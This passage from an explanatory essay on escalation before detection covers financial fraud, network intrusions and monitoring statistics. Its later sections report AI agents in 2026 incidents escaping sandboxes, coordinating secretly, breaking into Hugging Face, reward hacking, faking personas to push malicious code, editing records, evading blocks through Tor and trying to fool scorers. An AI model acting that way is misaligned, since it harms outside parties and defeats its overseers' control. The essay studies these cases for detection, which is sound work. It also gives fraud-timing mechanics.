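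The alerts also did not measure his hidden position. In October 2007 the bank questioned a €10 million breach of his desk's risk limit while he was hiding a position of around €30 billion. His managers four times raised his reluctance to take holidays, a warning sign that ACFE lists among those with the highest median losses. They accepted his explanation that his father's death was the reason.

### How the bank found Kerviel's position

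The discovery began with eight false trades that Kerviel had used to hide his 2007 profits. At the start of January 2008 he changed the records to show a small outside broker as the other party. On 7 January this produced a very high risk figure for that broker. A staff member asked him about it and later admitted not understanding the answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades, the warning disappeared, and the team closed the matter on 10 January.

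But a second team was calculating how much capital the bank needed to hold against its risks, using data from before the cancellation, so its results on 15 January still included the eight trades. Cancelling them couldn't resolve the concern this raised, and Kerviel's explanations didn't make sense to the people questioning him. By 18 January he was naming a different bank as the real trading partner. His superiors arranged to call that bank the next day, a Saturday, and discovered that the trades were fictitious.

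Société Générale then found the €49 billion position on 20 January. So the last and largest jump didn't set off the alarm that exposed him, but it was visible in the bank's cash payments. In the first 18 days of January, the bank made five payments of more than €500 million each to cover a shortage of deposits on futures, compared with only one in all of 2007. Nobody was responsible for noticing such a change. When the bank sold the position over the next three days, it lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the previous year's profit.

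Most of this account comes from the bank, which had an interest in finding that Kerviel had deceived his superiors. Mediapart reports that he always insisted they knew about his excesses, which they denied to investigators. Kane and DeTrask, cited by Brown and Steenbeek, suggest that managers at Barings may also have known about Leeson's positions and let him gamble to save the bank. If managers tolerated the bets in either case, the trader had less to hide, and his escalation is weaker evidence of how people behave when they are trying to avoid detection.

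### Small acts that prepare for a large one

In other frauds, the offender plans the large theft from the beginning. In card testing, for example, someone with a batch of stolen card numbers doesn't know which still work, so he makes a tiny charge to each. When a charge goes through, he follows it with a large one.

Suppose a fraudster has 1,000 card numbers and only 100 work. If he tried to spend 500 dollars on every card, 900 large payments would fail, and somebody would probably notice. If he first tests each card with a one-dollar charge, he can narrow the list to the 100 that work. A successful test gives him new information, and he is right to act on it.

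A thief who tests a stolen card with a one-dollar charge and then takes 500 always meant to take as much as he could, though the cardholder might think he grew bolder. The cardholder can easily miss one strange dollar on a statement, but a shop that normally handles 50 payments an hour will notice a thousand tiny ones testing different cards, most of which fail.

In bust-out fraud, a borrower opens credit accounts, pays every bill on time and waits while the lenders raise his limits. Then he draws all the credit he can and vanishes. If he spends 500 dollars on interest and fees over two years and his combined limit rises from 2,000 dollars to 24,000, that investment lets him steal an extra 22,000 dollars.

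He faces a version of the burglar's problem, because he has to decide how long to wait. Suppose his limit rises by 1,000 dollars a month and there is a 4 percent chance each month that the lenders close his accounts. Using the burglar's formula, he should wait as long as his limit is below

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.96}{0.04} = 24{,}000$$

dollars. After that, he has more to lose by waiting than he can expect to gain. The sudden withdrawal looks reckless compared with two years of careful payments, but it comes at the point where his plan works best. It doesn't matter to him that the lenders will notice, provided that he has gone by the time they do.

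A monitor has very little evidence of fraud before the withdrawal. The borrower's payments are real, but the baseline that the lender builds from them wrongly suggests that he will keep paying. Even the withdrawal isn't proof of fraud, since an honest borrower who has just lost his job may also use up his credit and stop paying. Waiting for the borrower to overreach doesn't help, because by then he has the money. The lender can limit the damage by raising credit limits slowly or by checking large withdrawals before they go through.

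### Does the rate of theft rise?

Rogue traders are far from typical fraudsters. In ACFE's 2026 data, the median loss was $104,000, but a few enormous cases raised the average to $1.457 million.

Larger totals in longer frauds don't prove escalation, as noted earlier, so the rough loss per month is more telling. The first three columns here come from ACFE, and the last divides each median loss by the midpoint of its range of durations:

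| Months before detection | Share of cases | Median loss (dollars) | Rough loss per month (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 33% | 40,000 | 13,300 |
| 7 to 12 | 23% | 100,000 | 10,500 |
| 13 to 18 | 9% | 150,000 | 9,700 |
| 19 to 24 | 13% | 168,000 | 7,800 |
| 25 to 36 | 9% | 250,000 | 8,200 |
| 37 to 48 | 4% | 429,000 | 10,100 |
| 49 to 60 | 4% | 800,000 | 14,700 |
| More than 60 | 5% | 1,115,000 | no midpoint |

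The monthly loss falls with duration for frauds of up to two years and then rises. In the last group it could rise or fall, because it would be about 15,500 dollars if the typical fraud lasted six years and about 9,300 if it lasted ten.

A change in who commits the frauds could be enough to produce the rise after two years. ACFE puts velocity, its term for loss per month, at 6,300 dollars for ordinary employees and 20,700 for owners and executives. If everyone in each group always stole at that rate, an employee caught after nine and a half months would have taken about 60,000 dollars, and an owner caught after 54 and a half months about 1.13 million. The owner's fraud would have lasted less than six times as long but cost almost nineteen times as much, without either person escalating. Since owners' frauds do tend to last longer, at least some of the rise probably comes from this.

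The falling rate in the first two years doesn't rule out escalation either. If people who escalate quickly also get caught quickly, people who keep their thefts steady will commit a larger share of the longer frauds. A single large theft discovered within weeks would also raise the rate for the shortest frauds.

ACFE's velocity figures can't show whether frauds escalate. ACFE reports an overall velocity of 9,400 dollars a month and describes it as the additional loss for every month that a fraud continues. But it calculates velocity by dividing the median loss by the median duration, which gives an average over the whole fraud. Someone who takes 9,400 dollars every month for a year has the same velocity as someone who starts at about 1,400 a month and works up steadily to about 17,400. Only the second has escalated, and a month's delay near the end costs that victim nearly twice the average.

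ACFE data show that velocity, the loss per month, varies widely with the type of fraud. False expense claims cost $1,900 a month and lasted a median of 18 months, while falsified financial statements cost $41,700 a month and lasted 24. Financial statement fraud may include more schemes that have to grow, since a company that invents profits one year has to invent more the next to show growth. To find out, researchers would need the date and size of each false entry, which investigators often recover from a company's books. Comparing the first half of each fraud with the second would test escalation much better than comparing short frauds with long ones.

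## What intruders do between entry and discovery

Timelines of computer intrusions show plenty of escalation, but much of it happens because the first machine an intruder gets into rarely holds what he came for.

Suppose an intruder gets a hospital receptionist's password. It lets him read her email and the appointment calendar, but he wants the patient records, which are on a server her account can't open. He has to search the network for the server, take over an account with wider permissions, and move from the receptionist's computer to others until he reaches the records.

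A similar sequence appears in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published with other agencies in February 2024. In general terms, the stages and their traces are:

| Stage | What the intruder does | What a defender might see |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Studies the target's staff and systems from outside | Usually nothing |
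| Entry | Gets into one account or machine | A login at an odd hour or from an unlikely place |
| Exploration | Finds out what else is on the network | An account contacting machines it has never used |
| Wider permissions | Takes over an administrator's account | New privileges, or password records in an unusual folder |
| Movement | Logs in to other machines | Connections between machines that don't normally communicate |
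| Final act | Steals data or disrupts systems | Large outgoing transfers, locked files or stopped equipment |

An intruder may go through the middle stages several times, because each new machine gives him more to explore.

None of these signs proves that someone has broken in. Administrators log in to many machines and copy account records for backups, and the receptionist may log in from abroad while on holiday. According to CISA, many organisations lack the baselines needed to tell the difference. Exploration can be easier to spot. An intruder who doesn't know the network may try many machines in a short time, which statistical tests can detect. He may also try a password that the defenders planted for him to find.

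Destroying evidence can also leave a trace. Honest staff seldom clear a computer's security log, so CISA recommends investigating whenever someone does.

### Why cautious intruders escalate too

An intruder who goes from one receptionist's account to controlling five servers has escalated, but early success may not have made him bolder. The burglar in the earlier model gains something from every burglary, so he has more to lose each time, whereas the hospital intruder gains almost nothing until he reaches the patient records.

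Let $V$ be what the records are worth to him, $L$ what detection would cost him, $k$ the number of steps he still has to take and $p$ the chance of detection at each step. He should go on when

$$(1-p)^k\,V > \left[1-(1-p)^k\right]L$$

Suppose $V$ and $L$ are equal and the risk is 10 percent per step. If he is seven steps away, his chance of reaching the records is 48 percent, so he shouldn't start. If he is six steps away, it is 53 percent and he should. Each step he completes leaves fewer to go, which makes continuing more attractive. He ends up taking over the whole route to the records even though he knew the exact risk from the start and never became more confident. (This assumes that the later steps are no riskier than the earlier ones. If he discovers that the hospital watches its records server much more closely, he may be right to give up just short of it.)

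A careful intruder can lower the risk of each step by going slowly or by behaving like an honest administrator, but he usually can't skip the steps. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes exceptions in which spies break into devices at the edge of a network and collect information as it passes through. They never have to move deeper, so they leave much less escalation to detect.

Some criminals break in only to pass their access to another group. The median time between the break-in and this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group may still wait before using the access, but defenders can't count on having hours to see whether a minor alarm turns into something worse. The victim sees a small intrusion grow into a serious one, but neither group has necessarily escalated, since the first may only ever break in and leave the damage to the second.

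### How long intruders go undetected

*M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) bases its dwell-time figures on intrusions that Mandiant, part of Google, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives intruders hidden access, averaged 393 days, though a few very long cases may have inflated that average.

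Mandiant also recorded how organisations first learned of the intrusions:

| Who revealed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own organisation | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware attackers typically lock a victim's files and demand money to restore them, so they have to reveal themselves at some point. A short dwell time in these cases may therefore reflect the attacker's speed rather than the quality of the victim's monitoring. Even the 41 percent could include victims who noticed the damage before they read the ransom demand, so it isn't necessarily the share who caught the intruder in time.

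Outsiders revealed a larger share of the cases that didn't involve ransomware. If every attacker who contacted a victim used ransomware, then ransomware made up about 32 percent of all cases, and outsiders revealed about 43 percent of the rest. This estimate is rough because attackers who steal data and threaten to publish it also contact their victims.

Mixing the two kinds of intruder makes the overall median hard to interpret. Suppose 60 of 100 intrusions in one year are ransomware attacks lasting 5 days each, and the other 40 are spying operations lasting 120 days each. The median is 5 days. If the next year brings 45 ransomware attacks and 55 spying operations, the median rises to 120 days, even though each kind of intrusion lasts as long as before.

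Something like this may explain the recent rise from 11 days to 14. Mandiant's report attributes the rise to the number of cases involving spies and North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, thinks attackers have probably become better at evading defences. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 percent, while the share with financial motives fell from 55 to 41 percent. These are shares of groups, not intrusions, but they make a change in the mix of attackers at least as plausible an explanation as better stealth.

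Like the fraud data, dwell-time figures leave out intruders who haven't been found, which probably makes espionage look rarer and shorter than it is.

Even when investigators find an intruder, the start of the record may be missing, because many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If an intrusion lasts 393 days before it is discovered, such an organisation will have lost the logs from the first ten months. Those logs would show whether the intruder started small, so the longest intrusions are often the hardest to use as evidence about escalation.

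### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government and its allies link to the Chinese state. China denies involvement. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of the group's intrusions into infrastructure on Guam and the US mainland to mid-2021. Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance disclosed the intrusions in May 2023.

Nine months later, CISA reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, which would mean since early 2019 or earlier. Investigators may have recognised the oldest intrusions only after they knew what to look for, much as the clerk's employer found her small thefts after the large one.

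The US agencies were highly confident that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure such as power and water during a future crisis or war. This aim gave it a reason to hold back. Once it had working accounts, it did little except explore the network and renew its access. It rarely installed malware, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so its logins wouldn't look unusual. Its access could have let it interfere with energy and water controls, but CISA concluded that it wanted to keep that access rather than use it immediately.

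The intruder still escalated, moving to four servers at one water utility over nine months. The last server was next to the systems that run the utility's equipment, and it held information that could have helped the intruder reach water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

Intruders also have to repeat forbidden acts to keep their access, because passwords change. In one network, Volt Typhoon probably copied account records from three central servers over four years. A 1 percent risk of discovery each month would add up to 45 percent over five years.

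Despite its restraint, the group stole data. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* describes an intrusion at a small power and water company in Littleton that began in February 2023. The hackers took information on operating procedures and the layout of the energy grid. Stealing such documents fits a plan for sabotage, but it is riskier for the intruder than waiting quietly. Mike Horka, who led an investigation of the group at the telecoms company Lumen, told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that he had also seen the group take documents about military operations. He thinks it is combining espionage with preparation for an attack.

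The industrial security company Dragos found that during 2025 Volt Typhoon moved towards interacting directly with operational devices and stealing sensor data, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. This may be escalation, but investigators could also have become better at seeing what the group does. It is weak evidence that early success makes intruders bolder, because governments had been publicly exposing the group for two years by then.

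### How outsiders found Volt Typhoon

Littleton's managers learned of the intrusion when the FBI phoned on a Friday in November 2023, about ten months after it began. Agents arrived the following Monday. The utility was already installing monitoring equipment from Dragos and rushed to get it running. The equipment confirmed that the intruders were moving between machines close to the utility's operational systems.

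So the escalation was visible once somebody was monitoring that part of the network. But Dragos sells the equipment, and its staff already knew there was an intruder to find. The case doesn't show that the same signs would have stood out to someone who didn't know that.

Lumen carries internet traffic, so it could detect Volt Typhoon from outside the victims' networks. *Silent Train* (2026), by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, describes the researchers' three years of tracking the hijacked devices through which the group reached its targets. The researchers notified hundreds of victims, and some of the investigations that followed uncovered how the hackers had got in. US officials also used other methods. SC Media's *US’s Volt Typhoon crackdown continues* reports that AI helped find some of the intrusions and that the National Security Agency (NSA) identified others through vulnerability scans.

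None of these accounts describes Volt Typhoon giving itself away by suddenly attempting something much larger. We can't rule it out, because the public accounts don't explain what led the FBI to Littleton. But Lumen's researchers were tracing the group's route to its victims, and tracing that route could expose an intruder who did very little once inside.

The group has also kept its visits short. Horka told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, that its sessions averaged about four hours, with extensive cleanup. An intruder who visited for four hours each month over five years would have a dwell time of five years but spend only ten days in total inside the network. Live monitoring would have few chances to notice him, so old logs could matter more than live alarms.

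It is hard to know how well this caution has worked. Kristina Walter of the NSA said in July 2025 that the group had "really failed" to stay hidden in US networks, according to The Record. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, thinks investigators will never find some of the sites the group has compromised. Walter may be right about the networks where the government caught the group, but she can't know how many others it is in. Lumen's observations show that the group remained active, though Horka told Kapko that they are not "a complete census" of what it has done.

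Long dwell times aren't purely a result of skill. Some of Volt Typhoon's victims are small organisations with limited security, and Lee doubts that many water utilities will ever be able to find such an intruder themselves. A less careful group might also have lasted a long time in the same networks.

### How an intruder's aim affects escalation

A ransomware group needs to control enough of a victim's systems that paying looks better than rebuilding. Mandiant found that these groups now go after backups and the systems that manage user accounts, so they need access to more machines and wider permissions. They escalate steeply and end with an act that the victim can't miss. A defender may have many signs but only a few days to act on them.

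A spy can stop exploring once he has found a good source of information, although he still has to get the information out. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's data may need to escalate even less, because an employer has already given them accounts and a reason to use them. Most of what they do will look like work if they only want a salary. Their median dwell time was also 122 days.

A monitor that looks for rapid escalation will therefore be better at catching ransomware groups than spies or impostors, so fast escalation can look more typical of intruders than it is.

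Volt Typhoon's aim gives defenders the least evidence to work with. Once it gets near the controls of a power or water system, it can wait for years, doing just enough to keep its access. Its largest escalation would be shutting the system off during a war, and by then it would no longer need to stay hidden.

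## What AI agents did after small breaches went unstopped

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far less discreet than Volt Typhoon. They had already crashed one of OpenAI's servers and set off two alarms, but OpenAI didn't stop them in time.

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. OpenAI was running many copies of a few models at once, training some and testing the hacking skills of others. It kept each copy in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other copies. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared server that supplied it.

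On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the server and failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the server held what OpenAI calls a message board. From there the breaches grew:

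| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the companies noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes | No alarm that OpenAI has described |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the notes | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server during a hacking test | A security tool flagged scanning of the network; staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
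| 4–6 July | Used the server so heavily that it went down | Staff found the takeover, replaced the server and blocked known routes |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board after tests resumed | No alarm that OpenAI has described |
| 10 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them | No alarm that OpenAI has described |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
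| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alarm; OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and the agents thought it might hold material about their test. They went from running commands on one of its machines to having administrator control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

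### The missed signals

The alarm on 27 June was correct. The staff who investigated it worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning, but scanning and break-ins look normal in a hacking test. Barings had a similar problem with Leeson, whose job gave him a reason to make huge trades.

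Staff responded more strongly to the outage a week later, but they focused mostly on the damaged server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered that agents were communicating. Staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests with agents that were still inclined to look for new routes.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads the models' written reasoning. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, although it is easier to design a monitor to catch an incident that has already been studied.

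### How the two companies found the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts through its security data connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. The company then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not which one.

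OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. It discovered its own part in the attack only after a separate breach. On 19 July, a security tool detected unusual activity connected with the shared server, where agents were taking over more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI took its first steps to stop the tests about five and a half hours after that alarm. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

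Escalation eventually revealed the agents to OpenAI, and a review of past activity then uncovered an earlier crime, much as one did for the clerk's employer. But this came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

### A population of agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

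No single agent seems to have escalated from a note in May to an attack in July. The agents in the July test were new copies, many of which ran for a few days. So if early success caused the escalation, something must have carried its effects from earlier agents to later ones. The two obvious candidates are the models' training and the messages agents left for each other.

### Shortcuts that training rewarded

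OpenAI trained these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in its high-scoring attempts more likely. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it wasn't supposed to see. It found a way to reach the program, copied it and received a reward. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

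Reinforcement learning could produce escalation without anything like the clerk's reasoning about risk. Training directly strengthens a shortcut that works and goes unnoticed, so the model doesn't need any belief about whether someone is checking.

The effect should be largest on tasks that the model can't solve honestly. Let $w$ be the share of attempts that use a forbidden shortcut, $s$ the chance that a shortcut succeeds, and $h$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Shortcuts then make up this share of the rewarded attempts:

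$$\frac{ws}{ws+(1-w)h}$$

Suppose a model tries a shortcut 2 percent of the time, and half of those attempts succeed. If honest attempts also succeed half the time, shortcuts make up 2 percent of the rewarded attempts, so training has no reason to favour them. If honest attempts succeed only 5 percent of the time, the share rises to 17 percent. If honest attempts never succeed, every reward goes to a shortcut. (Real training is more complicated than this, partly because what a model learns on one task affects how it behaves on others.)

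OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. Probing of the computer systems around the task also became more common in at least one of those runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted these incidents would have detected almost no change.

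This doesn't prove that the rewards caused the escalation. Models usually become more capable as training goes on, so later agents may have been better at sharing data without being any more willing to try. A comparison model trained without rewarded shortcuts would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

### Discoveries that agents passed on

On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the server and wiped the first message board, which accidentally tested how much the messages mattered. Agents had built a new board by 8 July. METR found that the agent behind the main new board spent about seven hours working out that it could leave messages there, apparently without knowing that other agents had done the same. The old messages therefore can't easily explain the new board. Training might explain it, since OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board was in use. Or perhaps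 any capable agent in the same position would have had the idea.

Once the new board existed, agents quickly copied each other's successes. Early on 11 July, an agent got Hugging Face's systems to reveal private files. Another did the same and posted instructions. The share of agents on the board who were taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. Agents who first found the board during this period joined in very quickly. They hadn't committed smaller breaches of their own first, so this part of the escalation looks more like recruitment than a gradual progression by each agent.

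The agents did observe some limits. One asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

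### Tasks that no agent could solve

The agent was probably right that its task was impossible. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text known as a flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

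METR reports a higher estimate from the test's creators, who think 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a model can get the right answer to one of these tasks by cheating.

The 93 percent figure is strong evidence that blocked tasks contributed to the incident, though possibly in more than one way. An agent that can't finish its task tends to keep working, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to work were more likely to use the message board. Some may have used it only because they spent longer looking around.

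A blocked task also wasn't enough on its own to make an agent use the board. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. If 20,000 of them had been spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have faced one that no model had ever solved, almost four times the number that used the board. Some of the others may have had too little time to find it, or may have run on models that were less likely to look.

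*ScopeBench* (2026) tests the effect of blocked tasks more directly. In each of its 30 hacking scenarios, the flag lies outside the limits that the agent has to respect, so the agent can't succeed without breaking the rules. The eight models tested crossed those limits in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. They had no run of earlier successes, at least within the test, so being blocked is often enough to make an agent overreach. But models with very similar abilities behaved quite differently, which suggests that their training matters too. The results don't show how often the same models would break the rules if they had a permitted way to succeed.

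Blocked tasks and rewarded shortcuts probably worked together in the OpenAI incident. A blocked task gives an agent a reason to try a shortcut, and during training, shortcuts earn a larger share of the rewards on blocked tasks than on other tasks.

### Experiments on small cheats that spread

Two experiments at Anthropic included a comparison that the incident lacks. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. The first rewarded it for flattering users about their political views, and a later one for marking unfinished work as done. They then gave the model a chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward, which it had never practised. It did so in well under 1 percent of runs, while a comparison model without the earlier training never did.

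This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding small cheats can lead to a larger one. But the researchers designed the sequence of steps, and the model rarely took the last one. Training the model to stop its milder cheating made it less likely to tamper with its reward but did not eliminate the tampering. Correcting early misconduct late may therefore undo only some of its effect.

The second experiment was closer to ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to fool the automatic checks on its code. They then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. Around the time the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also began to behave worse in unrelated tests. For example, it sabotaged code for detecting cheating, though no one had rewarded it for sabotage.

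The model's misconduct spread from cheating to quite different acts, whereas an arrest for theft didn't change how risky the young offenders in the Pathways study thought assault was. A change in the model's estimate of the risk is unlikely to explain the spread. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it cheated just as successfully, but the spread mostly disappeared. Cheating apparently led to other misconduct when the model learned it as something forbidden.

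Welsh's work on people would suggest the opposite, since he blamed escalation on excuses. Here an excuse supplied in advance prevented the worse behaviour.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape to do this.

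Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). AISI found no resulting harm.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

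This agent escalated after meeting resistance, so early success doesn't explain its behavior well. In that respect it was more like Leeson, whose bets grew with his losses, than like the clerk.

Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the rule-breaking, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Since nearly all of the unauthorised actions came from an Anthropic model, leaving messages for other agents probably isn't unique to OpenAI's training.

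The agent exposed itself by trying to get around a restriction. The site that hosted the software project was blocking some of the agent's activity, so the agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. On 28 July, three days after the unauthorised behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor and ended all the runs within an hour.

### Repeating the situation in simulations

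AISI then tested OpenAI's models in simulations of a similar situation, reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). AISI gave the models hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so the agents could not cause real harm.

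GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 percent, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, in 0 percent. All three models faced blocked tasks, so the differences must come mainly from the models. But these runs can't show whether GPT-6 Astra was more willing to attack or just better at it. Many runs ended while the agent was still struggling to create a fake account, so the true rates could be higher. The researchers had switched off safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

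In some runs, GPT-6 Astra submitted harmless contributions to a project so that a later malicious one would work, much as a bust-out borrower pays his bills on time before he defaults. An observer could mistake this for growing boldness.

Much of the behaviour seems to have depended on what the model took the rules to be. The researchers added one line to the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with an attack fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. In early experiments on its own incident, OpenAI similarly found that the instructions and software it uses in a public product could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 percent.

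In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. The automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. An agent that wanted to hide its plans from its overseer would have little reason to ask. Still, the model sometimes attacked after concluding that a target was out of bounds, and it deceived the simulated people outside the test. Souly and colleagues also think some of the behaviour may have occurred because the model suspected it was in a simulation.

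AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it tested for cheating in hacking challenges tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. The three models above therefore don't show that more capable models always break more rules.

### Hiding from the scorer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing, but mostly from the program that would score their work. Within hours of starting the main message board, they had figured out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read a record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

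Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that didn't exist. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when it gained the most participants. About 60 percent were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

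If the agents' aim was to pass the test, the attack was overreach as defined earlier, because they already had what they needed. But they went too far because they overestimated how closely the scorer would check their work, not because early success had emboldened them. Passing may not have been their only aim, since some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others.

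OpenAI found little evidence that the models tried to thwart human reviewers. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, although the agents often discussed how to get past automatic security checks. A few gave Hugging Face misleading descriptions of their uploads. About 7 percent of the records METR examined contained faked entries, but all the faked entries it found were small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. METR found at most six agents that considered reporting what was going on to humans, and none did.

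The incident is therefore weak evidence about how careful adversaries behave. The agents sent tens of thousands of messages over a few days on a server their developer owns, so they were not trying hard to avoid notice.

The lack of evidence that agents hid from people also calls for caution. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they relied heavily on AI to read them. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. AISI also found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so that reasoning is an incomplete guide. METR's records came mostly from a search for agents that had used the message board, so an agent that cheated alone and left no messages probably wouldn't have been among them.

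## How a monitor detects escalation

OpenAI's agents used a shared server so heavily that it crashed, but most escalation is harder to see because honest behaviour varies too. A monitor needs a way to tell whether an increase is larger than this normal variation.

The usual measure is the standard deviation, which describes how widely values spread around their average. Suppose a clerk's honest withdrawals average 50 dollars with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. A withdrawal of 80 dollars is then 3 standard deviations above her average. If her honest withdrawals follow a bell curve, fewer than 3 in 1,000 will be that far from the average in either direction.

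### Single readings and running totals

The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than 3 standard deviations above the baseline. It checks each reading separately, so the clerk could withdraw 79 dollars every day for a year without setting it off.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does take them into account. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The monitor keeps a running total $S$, which starts at zero. After each new reading $x$, measured in standard deviations above the baseline, it updates the total to

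$$\max(0,\; S + x - k)$$

and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit $h$. A common choice is $k=0.5$ and $h=5$.

Honest readings average zero, so subtracting $k$ makes the total tend to fall while the clerk is honest. Stopping the total at zero keeps her from building up credit. Without that floor, 100 honest withdrawals would bring the total to about −50, and she could then take an extra 10 dollars about 110 times before the total reached 5.

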